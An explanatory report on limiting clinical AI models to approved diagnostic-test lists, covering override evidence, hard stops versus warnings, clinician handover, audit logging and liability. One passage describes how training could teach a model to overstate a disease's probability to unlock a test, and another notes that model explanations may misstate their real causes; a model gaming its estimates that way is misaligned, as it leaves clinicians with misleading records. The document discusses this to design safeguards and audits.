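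Scans for pulmonary embolism provide firmer evidence than surveys, because they show whether the patient had a clot. At one American teaching hospital, the ordering software advised a D-dimer test before CT angiography for any emergency patient with a Wells score of 4 or less. Doctors overrode the advice for 589 of 2,993 scans (20%). A clot appeared on 4.2% of these scans, compared with 11.2% of those ordered in line with the advice.

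Most of the overridden scans were therefore negative, but 25 were positive, all in patients who had not had a D-dimer test. A rule requiring the D-dimer first would probably have delayed most of those diagnoses rather than prevented them. The doctors also scanned 26 patients whose D-dimer was normal and found no clots. That supports the guideline only weakly, because even if one in ten such patients had a clot, there would be about a 6% chance of finding none in 26.

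Newer figures reflect better on doctors who override the software. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces use of CT for pulmonary embolism* reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham found clots in 18.3% of scans that followed the software's recommendation and 14.2% of those that overrode it. Blocking the overrides would have stopped scans in a group where one in seven patients had a clot. Some of those patients would have got a scan another way, but the software was evidently poor at separating necessary scans from unnecessary ones.

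Whether a scan departs from the guidelines can also depend on which rule is used. In a study covered in AuntMinnie's *Why are doctors overriding CT guidelines for PE patients?*, doctors ordered 25%, 34.4% or 37.3% of embolism scans against the guidelines, depending on which of three scoring rules the researchers applied. Only 21.7% were unwarranted under all three. A hospital that enforced the strictest rule would have blocked about 16% of all the scans even though at least one of the other accepted rules supported them.

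None of these studies had reviewers judge each departure against everything the doctor knew at the time, so they don't show what share was justified. Their results suggest that the share isn't close to zero or 100%, and that it varies with the quality of the rule.

### Combining the lists

The simplest remedy is to permit the tests for every plausible disease, not just the most likely one. The table applies this to the gallbladder patient, using Bao and colleagues' guideline tests as the approved lists. The probabilities of cholecystitis (89%) and embolism (5%) are real, while those of pancreatitis (3%) and of pneumonia, bowel obstruction and "other" (1% each) are invented.

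| Cut-off | Diseases added | Tests added | Total permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cholecystitis | Abdominal ultrasound, abdominal MRI, HIDA scan | 3 |
| 5% | Pulmonary embolism | D-dimer, chest CT, ultrasound of the leg veins | 6 |
| 3% | Pancreatitis | Abdominal CT, lipase, amylase | 9 |
| 1% | Pneumonia, bowel obstruction | Chest X-ray, abdominal X-ray | 11 |
| 0% | The other seven diseases | Head CT, spinal fluid analysis, ECG, troponin, echocardiogram, natriuretic peptide (a blood test for heart failure), urinalysis, urine culture | 19 |

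The model could not have ordered the chest CT at the start with a cut-off of 6%, but it could have with a cut-off of 5%. No language model's estimates are accurate enough to reliably distinguish between the two. Lowering the cut-off to 1% would have added only eight tests to the original three, partly because diseases with similar symptoms share tests. The 12 lists together contain only 19 tests, a tiny fraction of those a hospital offers. Real lists would be longer and cover many more diseases, but a low cut-off would still exclude most of a hospital's tests.

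Combined lists work only if the true disease appears in the differential. Decision2Care's results are somewhat encouraging. In 139 of the 144 work-ups in which it misdiagnosed cholecystitis, the disease was still among the first five entries in its final differential. Listing the true disease is harder at the start of a work-up, as the Mass General Brigham study of 21 models showed.

A single cut-off also gives a missed clot the same weight as a missed bladder infection. Pauker and Kassirer's testing threshold is a better basis, because it falls as the benefit of treatment rises and as the harm of the test falls. For embolism, a developer might start from the 2% failure rate that specialists accept, and use a much higher figure for a disease that can safely wait.

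For the most dangerous diseases, the software could drop the cut-off and always permit the tests. This would protect patients when the model had not included an embolism or a heart attack among the possible diagnoses, but only if the model then ordered the test. It could also increase unnecessary scanning. A reasonable compromise is to always allow the cheap first tests, such as D-dimer, ECG and troponin, but keep the usual preconditions for scans. The gallbladder patient could then have had a D-dimer test. The result would probably have been high, if only because of the recent operation, and a high result would have made the chest CT available.

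### Rebuilding the list after each result

A list based on the wrong disease does less damage if the software rebuilds it whenever a result arrives. Suppose the gallbladder patient had started with the strictest list in the table. An ultrasound, which that list permits, should have shown that the gallbladder was missing. With cholecystitis ruled out, the remaining diseases would share the 11% that was left, and the probability of embolism would become

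$$\frac{0.05}{0.11} \approx 0.45.$$

Decision2Care gave the same figure after the abdominal CT, which may be a coincidence. The embolism list would now be open, so the restriction would have delayed the diagnosis by one test. Even that delay could be serious for a patient with a clot in the lung.

Rebuilding the list can also remove a test just before the patient needs it. In the patient with multiple sclerosis, an MRI scan showed no typical signs of meningitis, which lowered the probability of meningitis from 0.43 to 0.12. The spinal fluid analysis then raised it to 0.76. Software with a cut-off of 0.15 would have dropped meningitis after the MRI. It would also have dropped the spinal fluid analysis, unless bleeding around the brain, which can justify the same test, was still above the cut-off. To avoid this, a developer could let any new result add diseases but remove a dangerous disease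 only after a test that guidelines accept for ruling it out.

### Handing the case to a clinician

Even a long list will sometimes lack the right test, so the software needs a way to pass the case to a person. It is difficult to decide when it should do so.

After a work-up, Decision2Care can also estimate how likely its diagnosis is to be correct. In a simulation on the 546 admissions, Bao and colleagues accepted its diagnosis when this estimate was at least 0.70 and sent the other cases for review. Of the 269 accepted diagnoses, 265 were correct. The 277 cases sent for review included 67 of Decision2Care's 71 errors, so a clinician would have reviewed about four cases for each error.

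This method might also catch some of the harm that a restriction causes. When Bao and colleagues replaced the decisive results with normal ones, diagnostic accuracy fell to 22.2%, but the system kept only 4.2% of the cases. This differs from blocking a test, which returns no result. A hospital would also have to check the threshold on its own patients. The question comes at the end of the work-up, when a patient with an embolism may already have waited too long.

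In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let models choose at an earlier stage whether to make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information about the patient, or defer to a clinician. The researchers presented each of 50 synthetic cases with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence revealed, which produced 200 situations. They did not tell the models how much evidence remained hidden.

Qwen 3.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra saw identical evidence, but at least two of them chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three quarters of the evidence. Qwen tended to ask instead, and still did so in half the cases when it had all the evidence. If a hospital relied on the model to decide when to hand over a case, switching models could therefore change clinicians' workload and patients' safety, even if the approved lists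 stayed the same.

Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's three options with a choice between diagnosing and abstaining. With two options, Qwen made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With the third option added, it either correctly diagnosed 14 of the 32 cases it had got wrong or sent them to a clinician, but it lost 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses. After other gains and losses, correct diagnoses fell by 27, to 78, and wrong ones fell by two, to 30.

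Letting Qwen choose what to ask did not help much either. Its chosen question led to a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of cases, compared with 38.1% for a random question, a difference that could be due to chance. The chosen questions mainly seemed to make Qwen more willing to commit to a diagnosis. These questions covered symptoms and medical history, not laboratory tests or scans, and the data do not show when deferring would have been correct. Still, the results suggest that a model given an "ask a clinician" option will not necessarily use it well.

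On GPAgentBench-2K, the general-practice benchmark of Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 77% of the referrals that patients needed. Kimi K2.6 missed 40%, but it also failed to manage 72% of the patients a GP could have treated. Neither pattern would suit a hospital that relied on referral when a patient needed a test that was not on its list.

A fixed rule could trigger the handover instead. The software could prompt the model to choose a test from the full catalogue, and alert a clinician whenever that test was not permitted. In the gallbladder patient, the alert would have come when the model chose the abdominal CT, even though it still assigned high confidence to the wrong diagnosis. The rule would not help if the model failed to identify the right test, and a model that often chose pointless tests would produce many alerts.

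### Blocking or warning?

If clinicians receive those alerts, the hospital has to decide how easily they can override them. It could let clinicians dismiss a warning with a click, or block the order until someone else agrees to it. Trials of hospital ordering software show how each approach affects doctors.

Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial that they and their colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals and published in 2010. The trial included nearly 2,000 clinicians and concerned a combination of drugs, not a diagnostic test. Warfarin prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, especially if the patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In the control group, pharmacists followed the hospitals' usual practice of telephoning to warn about the combination. In the other group,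 software blocked the order, but clinicians could override the block by calling the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection.

The block had the effect the researchers intended. After 57% of the blocks, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the equivalent orders in the control group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

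But four of the 52 patients whose orders set off the block did not receive a drug they needed on time. One waited a day for warfarin, another waited three days for it, and a third waited three days for the antibiotic. The fourth, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment. The researchers found no record of an infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The ethics board still stopped the trial early, although it had initially been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical.

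The trial's main measure could not distinguish dangerous orders that doctors rightly abandoned from necessary ones that they gave up on. Evaluations of approved lists could have the same flaw if they counted every blocked test as a success. Strom later said, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, that hard stops "should be used extremely judiciously". His example was blocking isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Few diagnostic tests are so clearly wrong for every patient the rule covers.

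Blocks on duplicate blood tests are a closer comparison. The Cleveland Clinic first tried a warning when a doctor ordered the same test twice in a day, but doctors ignored it, according to *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* in Today's Hospitalist. The clinic then blocked duplicates of a dozen tests that the medical staff had vetted. Doctors insisted on being able to override the block by calling the laboratory and explaining why they needed the test. In a direct comparison, the block prevented 92.3% of duplicate orders, while a warning that doctors could dismiss prevented 42.6%.

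The block stopped 11,790 orders in its first two years and saved $183,586, about $16 per test, according to a summary on the website IVTeam. The clinic looked for harm to patients and received no reports of any. The design probably helped, because the clinic left out any test whose inclusion doctors disputed, and a technician could quickly remove a test from the block if a problem arose. The alert also showed the earlier result, so a blocked doctor usually already had the information. A patient who needs a test outside a language model's approved list has no earlier result to use instead.

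The clinic has since extended its hard stops beyond duplicates to genetic tests for inherited conditions, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship*. Patients with rare diseases often need these tests, and the evidence from repeated blood tests is much less reassuring about blocking them.

A hospital in New York State had a similar experience with warnings. Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts*, studied testing for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea. Of 89 patients who tested positive, 35 had taken laxatives in the previous two days, so the laxatives might have caused their symptoms. A warning did not lower the hospital's infection rate, even though a doctor contacted every colleague who ignored it. The rate fell after the hospital blocked the test for all patients on laxatives.

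That result is weaker than it sounds, because blocking tests lowers the reported infection rate whether or not fewer patients are infected. American hospitals report every positive test and can lose money if their rates are high. The researchers do not report checking the blocked patients for missed infections, and a patient who has taken a laxative can still have the infection.

Blocks, or "hard stops", are usually more effective than warnings. A Yale review of 32 articles, described in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, found that hard stops were more effective in three of the four studies that compared the two. According to the review, clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95% of alerts. None of the studies compared how often the two approaches harmed patients, which is what a hospital would most need to know before choosing a hard restriction.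 Warnings can still work in some settings. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* found favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of alerts meant to discourage unnecessary care.

All of this evidence concerns people, and only part of it applies to models. Doctors ignore warnings because they are busy and have seen too many of them. A model doesn't get tired, but it may still ignore an instruction, as GPT-4o did when it recommended tests outside its menu. It may also follow an instruction too strictly and omit necessary tests. Override rates among doctors are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would ignore a warning.

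The evidence on delays is more relevant, and the risk may be greater with a model. When software blocks a doctor's order, the doctor knows which test they wanted and can phone to request it. If the software removes a test from a model's menu without telling the clinician, the model selects something else, and the clinician may never learn that it would otherwise have ordered the missing test. Ordering agents such as MIRA could reasonably have a hard restriction on the orders they place themselves, provided the software shows each blocked request to a clinician who can approve it.

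### Naming a different disease to unlock a test

Users can get around any restriction tied to the suspected condition by naming another condition. For example, a doctor who wants a chest CT can write "rule out pulmonary embolism" even if they suspect something else.

Some evidence suggests that doctors change a suspected diagnosis to obtain a test. In one study in the Yale review, the researchers suspected that users had entered incorrect data to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. TechTarget reports that in another study, doctors took the fastest way through a compulsory pain assessment even if it left the record inaccurate and contradictory. In the Philadelphia trial, clinicians released seven of the 194 blocks by stating that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, though nothing suggests that these statements were false. None of these studies measured how often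 doctors change a diagnosis for this reason.

Training could also teach a language model to overstate the probability of a disease to get a test. Suppose a developer rewards a model for correct diagnoses and lets it order a test only if it gives the disease a probability of at least 5%. If raising the probability of embolism from 4% to 6% makes a useful scan available, training will tend to reinforce that change, whether or not the patient's findings justify it. The scan might help the patient, but the inflated probability would remain in the record, where it could mislead a clinician and distort the choice of later tests.

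Developers can make this less likely by estimating the probabilities separately. In Decision2Care, the model's answers about the differential don't affect which tests it may order, so it gains nothing by inflating them. If a developer did use those answers to decide which lists to open, they could come from a second model that doesn't see the lists and isn't rewarded for the final diagnosis.

It also helps to give both doctors and models an honest way to request a test that is not on the list. If the software accepts "this test is not on the list, but the patient needs it because…" and sends the request to someone who can answer quickly, there is less reason to invent a suspicion to justify the test. If the hospital monitors these overrides, it would also have a record of what its lists lack (see *How can the restriction be audited?*).

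## How can the restriction be audited?

If the software removes a test from the menu and the clinician doesn't think of it, the override log won't show that it was missing. A hospital therefore has to check separately whether the software followed the approved list, whether the list was right, and whether patients did better because of it.

### Obedience, the list and the patients

An auditor can measure compliance by comparing each recommendation with the list of approved tests that applied at the time. Under a hard restriction, compliance should be close to 100%, so it is more useful to check whether the software applied the list to the right facts. The auditor can do this by rereading a sample of health records and comparing them with what the model extracted, and by testing the software on invented patients who are easy to get wrong, such as one whose probability of embolism is exactly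 50% or one whose laboratory reports D-dimer in different units.

Software can score perfectly for obedience even if its list of approved tests is wrong. If a hospital accidentally left lipase and amylase off its list for pancreatitis, obedient software would block both tests for every patient in whom it suspected only pancreatitis. To find such mistakes, the auditor can start with patients who have a confirmed diagnosis, identify the test that established it, and check whether the software would have permitted that test when the patient needed it. This works only for patients who had the test anyway, for example before the restriction began or after an override.

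The Mass General Brigham study of embolism scans was an audit of this kind, on ordering software that doctors already used. The software may have applied its rule correctly every time, but when doctors overrode it, their scans found clots only somewhat less often than when they followed it.

Even a list that experts consider right might not help patients, because the model could leave out permitted tests or misread their results. To measure the benefit, the hospital has to compare patients with similar patients whose model was not restricted to a list, ideally in a randomised trial. Comparing diagnoses before and after the restriction can mislead because fewer tests find less disease, so the hospital has to look for missed diagnoses in later visits, admissions elsewhere and deaths.

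### What to record at each step

Hospitals already review missed diagnoses at morbidity and mortality conferences, where clinicians ask what they knew at each step and why they chose to do a test or not. Bao and colleagues designed Decision2Care's records for the same kind of review. The software logs every question sent to the model, the patient information available to the model, the probability of each option, and the rule that turned the probabilities into an action. The log averages 233 questions per patient, so nobody would routinely read all of it.

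Software with an approved list would also need to record the list and any override. The entry below shows the start of the work-up for the patient with abdominal pain after gallbladder surgery. Only the probabilities of cholecystitis and embolism are real, and the rest of the entry is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient information | Pain in the upper right abdomen; gallbladder surgery six days ago; no test results yet |
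| Suspected conditions | Cholecystitis 0.89, pulmonary embolism 0.05, all others 0.06 |
| List version | Cholecystitis list 3.2, in force since 1 September 2026; cut-off for suspicion 0.50 |
| Permitted tests | Abdominal ultrasound, abdominal MRI, HIDA scan |
| Blocked first choice and reason | Abdominal CT; not on the cholecystitis list |
| Model's choice from the permitted tests | Abdominal ultrasound |
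| Override and reason | Doctor ordered abdominal CT: "no gallbladder, so not cholecystitis" |
| Software | Versions of the model, its instructions and the ordering program |

The log should contain a copy of the patient information rather than a link to the health record, because the record keeps changing and a result that arrived an hour later could make a reasonable choice look careless. The log need not list every blocked test, since an auditor can work them out from the list version and the hospital's catalogue. But it should give the reason for blocking any test the model would otherwise have chosen, because a test missing from the list, an unmet precondition and a disease that fell below the cut-off each need a different fix.

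### Why the model's explanation is not enough

A language model can also write out its reasons, which are much easier to read than a table of probabilities. But Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) warn in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* that a plausible explanation may not reflect the factors that produced the answer. They cite research by Zeng and colleagues, who found that models often mispredicted how a change to the prompt would affect their own output. Reinforcement learning improved the predictions, but the improvement did not consistently indicate that the models had special access to their internal processes.

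Suppose a model recommends an ultrasound and explains that this avoids the radiation of a CT scan. The explanation is medically sound, but the model may have chosen ultrasound because the software didn't offer CT. An auditor can check by adding CT to the options and asking again. If the model now picks CT, avoiding radiation was not the deciding reason for its first choice.

Jiang and colleagues propose scoring a model's written reasoning from 1 to 5 in seven areas, including accuracy, uncertainty and safety. They stress that even a high score would not show what caused the model's answer. To find the cause, a researcher has to change the evidence or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. The scoring system is untested, so nobody knows whether two clinicians would give the same explanation the same score.

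Explanations are still worth keeping because they can reveal obvious mistakes. For example, a reviewer would immediately notice the error if a model wrote that the gallbladder was inflamed in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed.

### Reading the probabilities and changing the evidence

Decision2Care writes no explanations. Bao and colleagues looked at how its probabilities changed after each action, then altered the evidence to see which results the diagnosis depended on.

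In patients with pancreatitis, the probability of pancreatitis rose by an average of 0.42 after the lipase and amylase results. Troponin raised the probability of a heart attack by 0.30 in patients who had one. The clotting tests, which include D-dimer, raised the probability of pulmonary embolism by only 0.10 in patients who had it. D-dimer is mainly used to rule out a clot, but this measure counts only patients who had one. An auditor who ranked tests by these rises might therefore wrongly remove D-dimer from the embolism list.

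A rise in probability also doesn't prove that the final diagnosis depended on the result, because later results might have led to the same answer. Bao and colleagues checked this by deleting results from the completed record and repeating the diagnosis. Without lipase and amylase, accuracy fell by 54.1 percentage points, a net loss of about 20 correct diagnoses among the 37 pancreatitis cases that had those results. Deleting any other single source did not change accuracy in those cases.

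This method can miss results that support each other. If a CT scan and an ultrasound show the same abnormality, deleting only one might not change the answer, so the auditor should also try deleting both. The auditor needs to know how much the answers vary when the evidence stays the same. Changing the order of the options, the wording of the questions or the format of the record changed Decision2Care's overall accuracy by between −2.1 and +1.3 points, so a small change after deleting a result might not be caused by the deletion.

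The log fully explains why Decision2Care ordered a test only in the narrow sense that it records the action probabilities the controller acted on. The recorded differential diagnosis did not determine the order, because the software obtains it separately. If the log shows a high probability of embolism next to an order for a chest CT, suspicion of embolism may have prompted the order, but the log does not prove it. If the software used the differential to open approved lists, its probabilities would at least determine which tests were available.

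### Four confident errors

Bao and colleagues used these methods on the four cases in which Decision2Care was wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.70. In each case, a single imaging report raised the confidence from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85.

Three of the patients had cholecystitis according to the hospital's records. The model diagnosed one with gallstones but no inflammation, one with a blocked bile duct and one with bleeding in the abdomen. When the researchers deleted the imaging report, the model gave the recorded diagnosis in all three cases.

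The model arguably made no mistake in the case of abdominal bleeding. The patient had the CT scan the day after surgeons removed the gallbladder, and the report described a collection of blood from the operation. The model diagnosed the bleeding, while the hospital had recorded the disease that led to the surgery. An audit that only counted wrong answers would have treated this case as a model error.

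The fourth patient was the one with gallstone pancreatitis whose ultrasound report mentioned cholecystitis. Decision2Care had not ordered any pancreatic enzyme tests, but the hospital had measured lipase, so the researchers added the result to the model's evidence. The model's diagnosis was still wrong, but its confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician.

An audit of compliance with an approved list would not have flagged this case, since the model ordered nothing that such a list would forbid. Decision2Care had no approved list, so the model itself omitted the enzyme tests. If a list for cholecystitis had been in force, the tests could have been missing either because the model did not select them or because the software blocked them. Auditors can tell which happened only if the log records what the model would have chosen without the list.

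### Running the unrestricted model silently

The software can give the model the same patient information twice, once with the permitted tests and once with the hospital's full catalogue. The clinician sees only the choice from the permitted tests, and the software logs the other. Comparing the two choices shows how often the list blocked the model's first choice and roughly how much diagnostic information was lost as a result.

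The extra cost is small. A Decision2Care work-up takes a median of 2.2 seconds and costs about a quarter of a cent, while a MIRA-v2 work-up takes about a minute and a half and costs 4 to 15 cents. ACTMED would take hours to evaluate a full catalogue, but a hospital could run the evaluation overnight on stored patient information.

The invented log below covers ten steps in the work-ups of six patients. In every case the software showed the clinician a permitted option.

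| Patient | Choice from full catalogue | Choice from permitted tests | Information lost (bits) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D-dimer | D-dimer | 0 | Raised |
| 1 | CT pulmonary angiography | CT pulmonary angiography | 0 | Clot found |
| 2 | Abdominal ultrasound | Abdominal ultrasound | 0 | Normal |
| 2 | Abdominal CT | HIDA scan | 0.25 | Doctor overrode the list; CT showed diverticulitis |
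| 3 | Lipase | Abdominal ultrasound | 0.05 | Sent home; pancreatitis found two days later |
| 4 | Abdominal CT | Abdominal CT | 0 | Appendicitis found |
| 5 | Troponin | Troponin | 0 | Normal |
| 5 | Second troponin | Chest X-ray | 0.10 | Sent home; no disease found later |
| 6 | Head CT | Head CT | 0 | Normal |
| 6 | No further test | No further test | 0 | Sent home; meningitis found next day |

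A hospital could track five figures from such a log.

| Figure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations outside the list | Share of all recommendations shown to clinicians | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Blocked first choices | Share of steps at which the choice from the full catalogue was not permitted | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Estimated information lost | Expected gain of the choice from the full catalogue minus that of the permitted choice, averaged over all steps | 0.40 ÷ 10 = 0.04 bits |
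| Override rate | Overrides as a share of recommendations | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Missed diagnoses among blocked cases | Share of patients with a blocked first choice whose disease emerged only later | 1 of 3 (33%) |

The software followed the list of approved tests without error, but it blocked the lipase test for patient 3, who then went home with pancreatitis. This block lost the least information of the three when measured in bits, which do not account for how serious a disease is.

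The 33% is no higher than the rate among patients without a blocked choice, since one of those three also had a missed diagnosis. The list did not cause the missed diagnosis for patient 6, because the unrestricted model would have stopped at the same point. In a larger log, a higher rate among patients with a blocked choice would not prove that the list caused the errors, since patients with unusual symptoms are harder to diagnose and probably also more likely to need unlisted tests. A clinician has to judge for each patient whether the blocked test would have revealed the disease.

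If the list blocks many first choices, it may be too short, or the model may keep choosing pointless tests, so a panel should review a sample of the blocked choices. A low override rate might mean that the list is good or that clinicians do not know what the software blocked. It also helps to calculate overrides as a share of blocked first choices, which is one in three here.

The estimate of lost information is likely to be too high because the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate the option that scores best, is stronger when there are more tests to choose from. To correct for this, the software can simulate new results for the two chosen tests and calculate the difference from those. This removes the bias caused by random errors but not the bias caused by consistently misjudging a test.

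Running the unrestricted model silently cannot show whether it would have reached more correct diagnoses, because patients never have the tests it chose. Overrides produce real test results, but only for patients whose doctors disagreed with the list.

Rare harms also take a long time to appear. If the list caused a missed diagnosis in 1% of blocked patients, a hospital that followed 300 of them would still have about a 5% chance of finding none.

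### How much can people review?

In April 2026, the American Medical Association, the largest physicians' group in the United States, received a draft resolution recommending that medical staff meet regularly, perhaps weekly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations.

Reviewing every case could be a lot of work. In Bao and colleagues' study, intensive care doctors typically needed 3.4 minutes to predict whether a patient would die and another 1.2 minutes to review the model's prediction. At that rate, 500 patients a week would take nearly 40 hours, and disputed diagnoses could easily take longer. It would be more practical to review every missed diagnosis and override, along with a random sample of other patients. The random sample matters because somebody has already noticed a problem in the other reviewed cases.

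Many hospitals may adopt such software before anyone has done this work. Derek Angus, who helped write the report of a summit on AI in health care held by the medical journal *JAMA*, said that the most widely adopted tools were the least evaluated, according to Medical Brief. This is partly because researchers often cannot assess a tool fully until clinicians are using it, and because current methods of assessment are expensive.

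### When the list or the model changes

An auditor has to judge each recommendation by the list of approved tests in force when the model made it. Suppose a hospital replaced the fixed D-dimer threshold of 500 μg/L with the age-adjusted one on 1 October. For a low-risk 62-year-old with a result of 580, the list would have permitted a CT scan on 30 September but not on 1 October. An auditor with only the latest list would wrongly report the earlier scan as a violation.

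The hospital should keep every old version of the approved test list, with its dates, the guideline behind each entry and the name of whoever approved it. Before a new version takes effect, the hospital can apply it to stored cases and see which recommendations would change. A new model needs the same check, because two models can choose different tests from the same list.

Jiang and colleagues' advice on revising their scoring system would also suit approved lists. If researchers change the rules after seeing some results, they should keep the original scores, rescore all the affected cases, and test the new rules on cases they have not used before. A hospital that added lipase to its cholecystitis list because of patient 3 would find that the new list worked for patient 3, so it would need to test the list on later patients to learn whether it was better in general.

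### Differences between patient groups

An approved list can work badly for one group of patients even when its average results are good. Decision2Care's accuracy was 86.5% overall, but 99.9% for appendicitis and 45.7% for pneumonia. A hospital should break down its own figures by disease and by age, sex, ethnicity and language, because a list could affect these groups differently even if its rules are the same for everyone. For example, patients who are new to a hospital have shorter records, so the software is more likely to lack a fact that a precondition requires.

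To check that the list is fair, the hospital has to compare missed diagnoses across groups as well as rates of blocked choices. Even if the rates are equal, the list could block pointless tests in one group and necessary ones in another. Comparing missed diagnoses is difficult when groups are small. Bao and colleagues had only seven patients with bleeding around the brain, so one more correct diagnosis would have raised the accuracy for that disease by 14 percentage points.

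The law is one reason to look for such differences. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (November 2024) describes a federal rule that requires reasonable efforts to find and reduce discriminatory harm from clinical algorithms.

### Who answers for a missed diagnosis?

If the approved list excluded a test that a patient needed, the patient might sue the doctor, the hospital or the software's developer. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) reviews 803 American court cases and examines 51 decisions on physical injuries involving AI and other software. According to the brief, a patient who sues a doctor must show that the doctor acted unreasonably by following the model or departing from it. Models often work better for some groups of patients than for others, which makes it hard to prove that anyone could have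 foreseen a particular error.

If a hospital's own audit showed that the list of approved tests kept causing missed diagnoses in older patients, the hospital could hardly argue that the next one was unforeseeable. This gives hospitals a reason to act on their audits, but it might also discourage some from doing them.

The law may also discourage doctors from overriding a list of approved tests. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an analysis of how American law protects doctors who follow the standard of care, meaning what competent doctors would ordinarily do. The analysis concluded that the safest way for doctors to use medical AI is to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. Doctors can cite the approved list as a written rule if they follow it, but have to justify overriding it. However, the list probably wouldn't protect a doctor if most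 competent doctors would have ordered the excluded test.

In October 2026 the AMA published an issue brief, *Liability for clinical AI*, that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the software. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA considers it unfair to make doctors the last defence against harmful AI when they have little say in how companies build it or how hospitals use it. According to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the AMA also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, which make one party to a contract cover the other's legal costs.

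*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA went further in November, calling for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants any hospital, health system, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product to be held responsible for harmful errors that result. A compulsory approved list would seem to fit this description. However, the AMA lobbies for doctors, and its proposals are not law.

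Developers have sometimes escaped liability by leaving the final decision to doctors. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities was not liable because its licence gave doctors the final decision. This defence might be harder to use for a hard restriction, since the software prevents doctors from ordering some tests in the usual way. A quick override would strengthen the defence.

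Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how the software performs, because flaws are hard for hospitals to spot when they cannot see how the system works. Provider groups have asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Leaving the developer alone to monitor an approved list would make little sense, because the hospital holds the follow-up records and may have written the list.

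In the invented log, responsibility for what happened to patient 3 would depend largely on who left lipase off the cholecystitis list and what the doctor could see. If the developer supplied the list and the hospital could not edit it, the developer would be the most responsible. If the hospital wrote the list, or ignored earlier overrides for the same test, the hospital would be more responsible. If an alert showed the doctor that the software had blocked lipase, the doctor would have to explain why they did not order it anyway.
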